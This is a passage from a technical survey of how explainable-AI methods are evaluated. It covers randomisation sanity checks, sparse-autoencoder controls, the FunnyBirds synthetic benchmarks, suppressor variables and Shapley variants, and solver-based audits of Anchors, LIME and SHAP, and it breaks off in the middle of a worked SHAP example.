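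Randomising from the top down also leaves more of the network intact than it seems. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, whether its weights are learned or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark in both cases. Some networks, such as ResNet, also have skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map also hardly changed, which was correct because the network itself had hardly changed.

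Strongly active inputs also tend to stay influential when random weights replace the learned ones above them. Binder and colleagues compare a group of strongly active inputs to a neuron with a group of weakly active ones. If the groups are the same size and their activity differs by a factor of at least five, the paper's theorem implies that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong group at most about 6 percent of the time. A bright region in the lower layers will therefore usually remain bright in a faithful map.

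These arguments are weaker for the last step of the original test, where every weight was random and Guided Backprop still returned nearly the same map. Five of the six researchers also helped develop LRP, which does badly in the randomisation test, and they judge that test by a deletion test that has its own problems. We cannot tell from the contradiction alone which test is wrong. But the result about noise does not depend on the deletion test, and it is enough to support their main recommendation. They accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but would use the test only as pass or fail, not to rank the methods that pass.

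### Two repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. The smooth version averages the heat maps from 50 copies of the image, each with a little random noise added, before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. It also randomises from the bottom up, so that no learned lower layers remain. Gradient-based methods did worse than before, as Binder and colleagues would predict. The largest gap between methods in SSIM narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Most of the gap remained, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of it.

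The efficient version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how disordered each map is and calculates the relative increase after every weight has been randomised:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map from the random network, and $p_i$ is the share of pixels whose scores fall into the $i$-th of $B$ ranges. A random network produces more uncertain outputs, so a faithful map should become more disordered.

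This avoids rewarding noise, but it ignores where the scores are. Moving every bright pixel from the dog to the background would leave $\xi$ unchanged, because the map would still contain the same scores. So a method could receive a score of zero even if its map changed completely. On four combinations of network and data set, a random map, which should come last, sometimes ranked above GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP, though by small margins.

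The efficient version changed the ranking of the methods considerably. It put Guided Backprop ahead of gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues had found. Hedström and colleagues also checked the three tests with MetaQuantus, which scores a metric's reliability from 0 to 1. The original test was not the best in any of 16 settings, but the improvements were modest. The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74. Every explanation method they tried changed at least somewhat when the network did, so all passed the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend, though none did well in absolute terms.

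Researchers have taken up these criticisms unevenly. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which compares methods for satellite images, uses the efficient version of the test. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, still runs the original top-down test, but it replaces SSIM with rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions because of the work by Binder and colleagues. This change may not solve the problem, since unrelated noise also has a rank correlation of about zero.

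*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The paper describes an image classifier that produces its own heat map, and tests it by randomising all of its weights. By cosine similarity, the heat map appeared to clearly fail the test, because the maps from before and after scored 0.963. By two other measures, the maps were very different. Their highest-scoring tenths of patches overlapped by only 10.9 percent, close to the 10 percent expected by chance, and their rank correlation was negative. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative scores. For example, the scores (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) rank three patches in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99.

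### Random language models

The same control can test claims about the inner workings of a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, stands for one recognisable concept, such as legal terminology.

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model read passages in which a latent is active and write a description of it. A model then uses the description to judge which marked words in other passages activate the latent. If its judgments are accurate, the latent gets a high auto-interpretability score.

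*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to sparse autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. In the larger models, the auto-interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a further control, the researchers replaced each word in a trained model's input with new random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

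The last control suggests why a random model does so well. An ordinary random model represents a given word with the same input numbers every time, and its random layers do not erase that information. A latent can therefore respond to a single word, and a description such as "active on the word *serendipitous*" is easy to confirm. Heap and colleagues found that latents in random models tended to respond to one or a few words. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which fits the idea that they represent more abstract concepts.

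This failure differs from that of Guided Backprop on the X-rays. The autoencoder may describe the random model correctly, since that model does carry information about individual words. The mistake is treating a high score as evidence that the trained model learned something interesting. The result also has limits, since random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest models, and earlier researchers had found clear differences between trained and random versions of single-layer models and of models trained on chess.

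Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed the dictionary entries at random values. In another they fixed the weights that decide when each latent is active, and in a third they let the dictionary entries move only a limited distance from their random starting points. On standard measures, these restricted autoencoders came close to fully trained ones:

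| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a known concept with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making a targeted change to what the model knows | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted autoencoders were not entirely random, since training could still adjust their other parts. But if the usual measures depended on finding the right dictionary, fixing its entries near random values should have worsened the results much more. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures cannot establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They do not claim that autoencoders never find such features.

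Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, extend the argument to most ways of studying a network's internals. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions using the standard analysis of the time. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

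As an AI equivalent of the salmon study, Méloux and colleagues randomised all the weights of BERT, a language model, and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of its activity correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, also predicted this better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. They consider cases harder when an effect is well above chance but no larger than in a random network.

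They propose comparing every finding with the results of the same analysis on randomised networks. Twenty randomised networks are enough for a basic test. If the trained network gives a stronger result than all 20, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, just under the usual 5 percent threshold. Testers can also use milder controls, such as randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained copy, to find out where an effect comes from. Several of these controls need no more computation than running the model once, so they are feasible for large language models, unlike retraining after deletion.

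Méloux and colleagues call this "a low bar". A network often contains several mechanisms that could each produce the same behaviour, and researchers can find many incompatible explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. All of these explanations might disappear in a random network and so pass the test. When several explanations fit, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all of them instead of picking one.

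## Synthetic data with known answers: from FunnyBirds to time series

Randomisation tests cannot confirm that an explanation is right. Researchers need a known answer to check it against, which they can get by building the data themselves.

If a known rule determines the labels, it is the right explanation of a model's predictions only if the model learned it. Guidotti avoided that assumption in 2021 by using hand-written rules as the model. According to Stefanowski, Guidotti found that explanation methods could imitate such a model's outputs well and still miss some of the features in its rules, especially when there were many. But hand-written rules cannot test methods that need access to a trained network's internals, as Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti point out in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026).

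A third approach is to train an ordinary network and measure what it relies on by removing one meaningful part of the input at a time. The tester must be able to remove each part cleanly, which is hard with photographs.

### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) solved this problem in *FunnyBirds* by creating their own pictures of cartoon-like birds. Each bird has a plain body and five parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. They picked 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations at random to be the species. A network has to name the species from a picture with random lighting, viewpoint and background objects. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures. A human expert identified 97.4 percent of the test birds.

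A computer renders the pictures, so it can also render the same scene without the bird's beak. That picture would still be out of distribution for a network trained only on complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed between zero and five random parts from each bird in half of the training pictures. When an incomplete bird could belong to several species, they counted all of them as correct during training.

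The importance of part $j$ is the drop in the network's score for the species when that part is missing:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture and $x \setminus S_j$ is the same picture without part $j$. If removing the tail lowers the score from 12 to 5 and removing the beak lowers it from 12 to 10, the tail's importance is 7 and the beak's is 2.

To mark a heat map, Hesse and colleagues add up the pixel scores inside each part and compare the order of the five totals with the order of the measured importances. Their correctness score is

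$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

where $\rho_n$ is Spearman's rank correlation for picture $n$ and $N$ is the number of pictures. A score of 1 means the order is always right, 0.5 means no relation on average, and 0 means the order is always reversed.

FunnyBirds tests 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. The table gives the correctness scores of four methods on three types of network. RISE hides random regions of a picture many times and scores each pixel by how well the network does when that pixel stays visible.

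| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| GradCAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The best result of all 24 was 0.79, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.58. The methods did much better on completeness, a group of tests that check whether an explanation picks out the right parts, regardless of their order. Integrated Gradients scored 0.95 for completeness on VGG16. Hesse and colleagues suggest the gap may arise because the methods estimate relative importance poorly, or because one number per part is too simple a summary of what the network does.

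The methods' ranking also depends on the network. GradCAM was slightly ahead of RISE on VGG16 and clearly behind it on ViT-B/16. When Hesse and colleagues retrained some of the networks, correctness scores changed by up to 0.03, so the smallest differences in the table mean little.

LIME's overall average of about 0.3 should be read with caution because the full results count its undefined correctness scores as zero, which lowers the average. Hesse and colleagues used LIME to produce maps that mark each pixel as important or unimportant, and correctness is undefined for these maps because they cannot be ranked. LIME's completeness was much higher, between 0.86 and 0.91.

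ProtoPNet scored lowest on correctness, at 0.24. It is a network with built-in explanations that compares patches of a picture with stored patches from the training data. Of 1,000 matched patches, only 510 touched the same part of the bird as the stored patch, and about a quarter touched no part. People in Stefanowski's survey liked ProtoPNet's maps best, although those maps came from different pictures and networks. The low score partly depends on how Hesse and colleagues converted patches into scores for parts, and they accept there may be no single correct way to do this.

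### Outlines, sequences and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to three other types of data. The F1 score in the last column accounts for both false positives and false negatives, and a perfect score is 1.

| Data | What the model receives | How the tester changes a part | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | The bird as a white shape on black | Paint the part black | 0.89 |
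| Time series | The distance from the bird's centre to each point along its outline, up to 1,251 numbers | Remove the part from the picture and trace the outline again | 0.63 |
| Tables | Three numbers between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01 | Lower one number by a single step | 0.98 |

Some species differed only in colour, so 47 of the 50 remain as silhouettes. For the tables, the label is 1 whenever

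$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

The time-series model is often wrong, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this does not matter because they measure what influenced the model's output, not what defines the species. This is right in principle, since a wrong prediction also has causes. But the measurement requires clean removals, and these look less clean than those in the original FunnyBirds. Painting an eye black leaves a hole in the head, which a bird drawn without eyes would not have. Removing a wing changes the length of the outline, so later points shift position in the sequence.

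They tested nine methods, counting two versions of T-SHAP, which computes Shapley values for stretches of a time series. LORE fits a small decision tree near the input. The main measure, called similarity, scales the true importances $g_j$ and the explanation's scores $e_j$ so that each set adds up to 1, and then calculates

$$\text{SIM} = \sum_j \min(e_j, g_j)$$

If the true importances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an explanation gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the similarity is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect explanation.

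| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding window | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

On silhouettes, no method came close to 1. The three gradient-based methods had the highest averages, but their standard deviations were about 0.43, which suggests that they did very well on some pictures and very badly on others. A second measure, of whether high scores fall on relevant pixels more often than on random ones, reversed the order. LIME came first with 0.93 and KernelSHAP second with 0.85, while the others scored between 0.50 and 0.57, close to the chance level of 0.5. LIME and KernelSHAP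 first divide the picture into patches, which separates the bird from the background. They therefore located the bird well but were poor at identifying which of its parts mattered.

On time series, RISE was best on all three measures that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used. KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, failed almost completely. The researchers suspect this was because it treated every point of the outline as a separate feature, and because they compared each series with only a few typical ones to save computing time. The 0.007 result therefore reflects this set-up more than SHAP in general.

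Gradients score near-perfectly on tables because the benchmark defines importance as the effect of changing a feature by 0.01, so the gradient method almost repeats the calculation that produced the answers. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT score lower because they measure something different, comparing the input with a baseline of zeros.

That other quantity can be more useful. Take the input (1, 1, 1), where the sum in the formula is 0.875 and the label is 1. Lowering any of the numbers by one step changes the sum by less than 0.0001, so the output of a model that learned the formula would hardly change, and all three importances would be close to zero. Yet setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.375 and changes the label, while setting either of the others to 0 leaves the label unchanged. The benchmark misses the importance of $x_1$ here, just as the gradient misses the importance of income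 for an applicant whose income is far below a bank's threshold.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method does well everywhere and that different families of methods suit different types of data. Their results support the first claim better than the second, because the models, the removal rules and some settings changed along with the type of data. Only LIME and KernelSHAP ran on all three types.

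### Correct about the model or about the world

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ground truth. The first is which features relate to the outcome in the process that generated the data. The second is which features influenced the model's output, even if the model learned something false. They use the second, as do Hesse and colleagues, while other benchmarks use the first. The two can differ even when the model is perfect.

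Suppose repayment depends only on an applicant's regular pay. The bank's form asks for total income and, separately, for one-off bonuses, which are unrelated to regular pay. With regular pay as the signal and the bonus as noise,

$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}$$

The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers regular pay exactly. The bonus is a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the outcome by itself but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same equations to show why a model's weights can mislead. The weights are 1 and −1, which suggests that the features are equally important.

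Whether the bonus is important depends on the definition. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish several meanings of an irrelevant feature. Applied to $x_2$, their definitions give different answers:

| What "important" could mean | Is $x_2$ important? |
|---|---|
| The model's output changes when only $x_2$ changes | Yes |
| $x_2$ by itself carries information about the signal | No |
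| $x_2$ adds information once $x_1$ is known | Yes |
| The best possible prediction is worse without $x_2$ | Yes |
| Changing $x_2$ in the world would change the signal | No |

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that for most purposes the answer should be no. It proposes the statistical association property, under which a method may call a feature important only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. Many popular methods lack this property, and the paper lists LIME, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals among those that give credit to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses such methods mathematically.

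They argue from how people use explanations. A scientist looking for the causes of a disease would waste time on a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* describes the danger that a doctor may reject a sound model because the explanation highlights a variable unrelated to the disease. A hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex may be using that attribute to remove its influence from other features. Deletion tests do not catch the problem, because the model does predict worse without the suppressor. The problem also occurs in readable models, even one as simple as $x_1 - x_2$.

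Haufe and colleagues also question whether the model "uses" the bonus at all. Without the bonus, the applicant's total income would fall by the same amount, and the output would stay the same.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) take the opposing view in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. They want to explain how the output depends on those numbers, and for that purpose one may change a single input and leave the others alone. They do not discuss suppressors, but on their account $x_2$ clearly matters, since entering a smaller bonus raises the output. The higher output would also be correct, because the edited form would describe someone with the same total income and more regular pay.

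Both sides are therefore right about different changes. "Your bonus counted against you" is true of the number on the form, but "turn down the bonus" would be bad advice.

The dispute affects the actual scores. Take an applicant whose regular pay is £1,000 above average and whose bonus is £3,000 above average. In thousands of pounds relative to the average, $x_1$ is 4, $x_2$ is 3 and the output is 1. If pay and bonuses are normally distributed and vary equally, the scores are:

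| Method | Total income | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP's shortcut, which treats features as independent | 4 | −3 |
| SHAP's definition, which averages over likely values | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| cc-Shapley | 1.5 | 0 |

In the second row, we can't infer anything about regular pay from the bonus alone. We would estimate regular pay at 2 above average from total income alone, and adding the bonus corrects this to 1. The bonus therefore contributes 0 when it is added first and −1 when it is added after total income.

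In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between the first two rows depends on the question. They trained a model on Lending Club loans and let imaginary applicants set their highest-scoring features to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when applicants used the shortcut's scores, because the shortcut gives scores only to features that the model uses. In a second experiment, a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and SHAP's definition found more of the 40 than the shortcut did. This supports using SHAP's definition for discovery, but the definition would not satisfy Haufe and colleagues, because it still gives the bonus −0.5.

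The third row comes from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*. Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a test for diabetes. Blood glucose follows the formula

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate intake and $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others. A reading of 125 fits a healthy patient with an intake of 100 and a diabetic patient with an intake of 0. A good model therefore lowers its estimate of diabetes when $C$ is high, and ordinary Shapley values record this. A careless reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

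To prevent this, cc-Shapley scores each feature as if someone had set the other features by hand. A total income set by hand no longer depends on the bonus, so knowing the bonus does not help and the bonus scores zero. The method requires knowing which variables cause which, and a bank may not know this. The scores also no longer have to add up to the model's output. In the example, they add up to 1.5 (1.5 + 0) instead of 1.

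The statistical association property has its own weakness, which is that it rules out features that are informative only in combination. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coin tosses is heads. Neither toss alone is informative about the outcome, so under the property a method may not highlight either, although together they determine it. Martin and Haufe accept that judging features one at a time misses such combinations, and cc-Shapley would credit both tosses.

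The position about the model fits a refused applicant better, because the refusal came from the model, while the one about the world fits a researcher looking for the causes of a disease. Haufe and colleagues come close to accepting this division when they write that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses, and that there can be several notions of a correct explanation. But a benchmark's designers have to choose one, and its scores are easy to misread if the choice is unclear. *XAI-TRIS*, a set of artificial images, scores explanations against the pixels that carry the class signal. Scores were lower when neighbouring background pixels were correlated, probably because the background then contained suppressors. A heat map that highlighted such pixels would score lower even if the network really used them. In *GECOBench*, a similar benchmark for text, only the gendered words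 that the researchers altered count as correct. If a language model had learned elsewhere to associate other words with gender and still relied on them, a faithful explanation would score lower for including them.

### What the measured answers leave out

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately. This is a strong assumption for their birds. The 50 species are a small share of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so by a simple count, four of a bird's five parts are enough to identify it more than nine times out of ten. In those cases, an ideal network would be just as sure of the species without the fifth part. The measured importance would then reflect only how far the raw score moved, and could miss that the network relies on having at least one of two parts, such as the tail or the wings.

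As with infidelity, the correctness score favours methods that resemble its own calculation. Occlusion, which also removes one part at a time, would get a perfect score by definition. Exact Shapley values for the same five parts average over many combinations, so they could rank the parts differently and score lower without any error in the calculation. RISE also hides regions and records the output, which may partly explain its good results.

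It is also uncertain how far the results carry over to real models. The results hardly changed when Hesse and colleagues added realistic backgrounds and textures, because the networks learned to ignore these additions. This is mildly encouraging, but the birds still had five parts with clear borders, and the networks had been trained on incomplete birds, whereas most networks in use have had no such training. Hesse and colleagues recommend combining their tests with others on natural images.

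Haufe and colleagues regard such benchmarks as partial validation, particularly useful for finding counterexamples. If a method fails on a simple model with a known answer, there is little reason to trust it on a complex one. But such a failure counts against a method only if the method and the benchmark use the same definition of importance, which was not the case for Integrated Gradients on the tables.

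## Checking Anchors, LIME and SHAP against exact computation

Synthetic data provide known answers for models that researchers build or train for the purpose. For some ordinary models, a computer can work out certain facts exactly, such as whether some of an applicant's answers on the form were enough for the bank to refuse the application, whatever the other answers were. Researchers who develop formal explanations have used such facts to check Anchors, LIME and SHAP, and the three methods did badly in most of their tests. The tests are fair only to the extent that the methods aim to establish the same facts.

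### How a solver checks an explanation

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the model's output whatever values the other features take, with nothing to spare, so that dropping any one of them breaks the guarantee. For a model $f$ and an input $v$, a set of features $S$ guarantees the output if

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow f(x) = f(v)$$

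Every possible input that agrees with $v$ on the features in $S$ gets the same output as $v$. In the earlier example, the bank refuses anyone with a low income or a recent default, so for an applicant with both, either one is a sufficient reason for the refusal.

Trying every input quickly becomes impossible, since a form with 30 yes-or-no questions allows more than a billion combinations of answers. Researchers use a solver instead, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The check has four steps:

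1. Write the model as a set of constraints.
2. Add constraints that fix the chosen features at the applicant's values.
3. Add the constraint that the output differs from the one the applicant received.
4. Ask the solver for an input that satisfies all of these. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample to the explanation. If it proves that none exists, the chosen features guarantee the output.

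To find a sufficient reason, the procedure starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time, repeating the check after each attempt.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, illustrate this with a small model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model consists of boosted trees, small decision trees that each add a number to the score of one class, and it picks the class with the highest total. Here each class has one tree with one question. An animal that gives milk gets more than 0.3 points for "mammal", and no other class can score more than 0.285, which "bird" gets for feathers. When explaining why the model classifies a bear as a mammal, the procedure can therefore safely drop the absence of feathers. When it tries to drop milk as well, the solver finds a counterexample, a feathered animal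 without milk that the model classifies as a bird. The procedure therefore keeps milk and drops every other feature, which leaves "gives milk" as the whole sufficient reason.

For a pit viper, Anchors returned the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad also fits this rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The exact procedure returned six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The model's scores show that venom could replace the tail in this list, so the snake has at least two sufficient reasons. The order in which the procedure tries the features determines which one it returns.

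The solver can also record its proof so that another program can check it. But the procedure needs full access to the model and a way to write the model as constraints, whereas Anchors, LIME and SHAP can work with only the ability to run it.

### Counting the exceptions to Anchors' rules

Anchors estimates each rule's precision, the share of covered cases with the same output. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, compared these estimates with a count. For a rule $A$, they calculated

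$$\frac{\#\{x : x \text{ fits } A \text{ and } f(x) = f(v)\}}{\#\{x : x \text{ fits } A\}}$$

where # stands for the number of possible inputs in the set.

The models were binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations can take only two values, so they can be translated into logical formulas. They were small, with about 25 neurons per layer, yet the formula for one of them had 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses. An exact count was infeasible even at this size, so the researchers used a program that approximates it. The program's formal guarantee allows a count to be wrong by a factor of 1.8, but earlier studies had measured a typical error of about 4 percent.

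Rules were computed for 300 randomly selected inputs from each of three data sets, and *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) gives the averages. "Nearby" inputs fit the rule and differ from the original in at most half of the remaining features.

| Data | Anchors' estimate | Counted over all inputs | Counted over nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (US census) | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
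| Lending Club loans | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

On the income data, the average rule failed for about a third of the inputs it covered, although Anchors had estimated a failure rate of one in a hundred.

However, the two figures measure slightly different things. The count gives every combination of answers equal weight, while Anchors fills in the missing answers from real data. Suppose a bank refuses all applicants with low incomes except those with more than £1 million in savings, and the form has a yes-or-no box for such savings. The rule "low income means refusal" fails for half of the possible combinations. But if only one low-income applicant in a thousand has that much money, the rule holds for 99.9 percent of real applicants. The gap in the table therefore reflects both errors in Anchors' sampling and the difference in weighting,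 and the experiment does not separate them. Weighting inputs by how common they are would have separated the two.

### How often the three methods passed

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied a stricter test, in which an explanation fails if it has a single counterexample anywhere. They trained boosted trees on five data sets, with 50 trees per class and a maximum depth of three. They computed an explanation for every distinct record and checked it with the solver. The 2019 paper covers LIME and Anchors, and Ignatiev adds SHAP. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of explanations with a counterexample. The last two give the average number of features in Anchors' rules and in the sufficient reasons the solver found.

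| Data | LIME | Anchors | SHAP | Length, Anchors | Length, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.3 | 80.5 | 70.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending Club loans | 24.0 | 3.0 | 17.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 94.1 | 99.4 | 85.9 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 71.9 | 84.4 | 60.4 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 85.3 | 99.7 | 63.0 | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Some of the valid explanations contained unnecessary features. On the German credit data, all of SHAP's valid explanations did, so none was a sufficient reason.

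The number of features needed to guarantee an output explains much of the pattern. In the Lending Club model, one or two features are usually enough, and short rules are mostly correct. The German credit model typically needs nine of its 21 features, so a rule with two conditions is unlikely to be correct.

A failure means different things for different methods. LIME and SHAP return scores, with no guarantee that the highest-scoring features fix the output. To get a testable set from LIME, the researchers set the number of features it returned to the length of a sufficient reason they had already computed. Ignatiev does not explain how he converted SHAP's scores. A failure for either method shows that the top features are not enough to fix the output, which is useful to know but does not make the scores wrong. Anchors produces rules that are closer to what the solver tests, but they are designed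 to allow exceptions, so a rule that holds for 999 of every 1,000 inputs fails just as a useless one does. The count by Narodytska and colleagues gives a better idea of how serious the exceptions are.

The solver is fast enough for everyday use on models of this kind. Checking one explanation took 0.17 seconds or less on average for four of the data sets, and 1.33 seconds for German credit. Ignatiev and colleagues can also repair an explanation that fails. Their algorithm starts with all of the applicant's answers and tries to drop those outside the faulty explanation first, to keep as much of that explanation as possible. For the pit viper, it kept "no milk" and "no fins" from Anchors' rule. A repair took less than half a second on average, except on the German credit data, where it took about eight seconds.

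### Which inputs should count?

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, describe an anchor as a probabilistic extension of a sufficient reason. A sufficient reason guarantees that the output stays the same, while an anchor makes this highly likely if the missing features are filled in according to some distribution. *Nothing Else Matters*, a 2016 paper that introduced an early version of Anchors, measured precision on a separate set of test data. Those data contained only inputs that had actually occurred, so an exception that no real applicant will ever meet does not count against an anchor.

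Some of the researchers behind the audits partly accept this. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) point out that a solver considers combinations that can never occur, such as a husband who has never married. This makes sufficient reasons longer than necessary and produces meaningless counterexamples. They therefore extract rules from the data and give them to the solver as further constraints. To find these rules, they treat each feature in turn as the output to predict and collect short rules that hold without exception.

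In a simplified model of the income data, the only sufficient reason for one man's prediction consists of his education, marital status, occupation and relationship ("husband"). If the solver is given the constraint that all husbands are married, his relationship determines his marital status, so marital status drops out of the reason. Yu and colleagues report that the measured correctness of LIME, SHAP and Anchors can improve significantly when the solver excludes impossible inputs. Some of the failures in the table above therefore probably come from inputs that no model would receive.

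But not all of them are. The toad that broke the pit viper rule was an ordinary entry in the data set, and Ignatiev mentions finding many similar cases. A rule with no exceptions in the data may still have exceptions in the world. If no past applicant was both retired and self-employed, the solver will treat that combination as impossible, and its guarantee will not cover the first applicant who is both. Yu and colleagues therefore identify which rules each explanation relied on, so a person can reject the doubtful ones.

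Adding such rules can also make an exact method cite a feature that the model ignores, which it otherwise avoids. In the earlier example where income and postcode coincide, low income is the only sufficient reason for a refusal when all possible inputs are considered. If a rule learned from the data says that everyone in one postcode district has a low income, then living there also guarantees a refusal, and postcode becomes a second sufficient reason.

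Anchors' standard seems more sensible for predicting how a model will treat typical applicants. A bank that wants to assure an applicant that nothing else on the form could have changed the outcome needs the stricter standard, with as few assumptions as possible about which answers can't occur.

### A score of zero for the feature that settles the output

The audits tested the software's output, so approximation might explain some of SHAP's failures. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that SHAP's definition is itself at fault. One of their examples, first published in their *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), is small enough to work through by hand.

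The model has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. It returns 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it returns −½ if $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 if $x_2 = 1$. The input to explain is (1, 1), for which the output is 1. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 guarantees this output whatever the value of $x_2$, and $x_1$ is the only sufficient reason.

SHAP needs the expected output for each set of known features:

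| What is known | Inputs still possible | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | (−½ + 3/2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = ¾ |
| $x_1 = 1$ | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | (3/2 + 1) / 2 = 5/4 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 |

Averaging the changes over the two possible orders gives the scores:

| Order | Change due to $x_1$ | Change due to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | 1 − ¾ = ¼ | 1 − 1 = 0 |
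| $x_2$ first | 1 − 5/4 = −¼ | 5/4 − ¾ = ½ |
| Average | 0 | ¼ |

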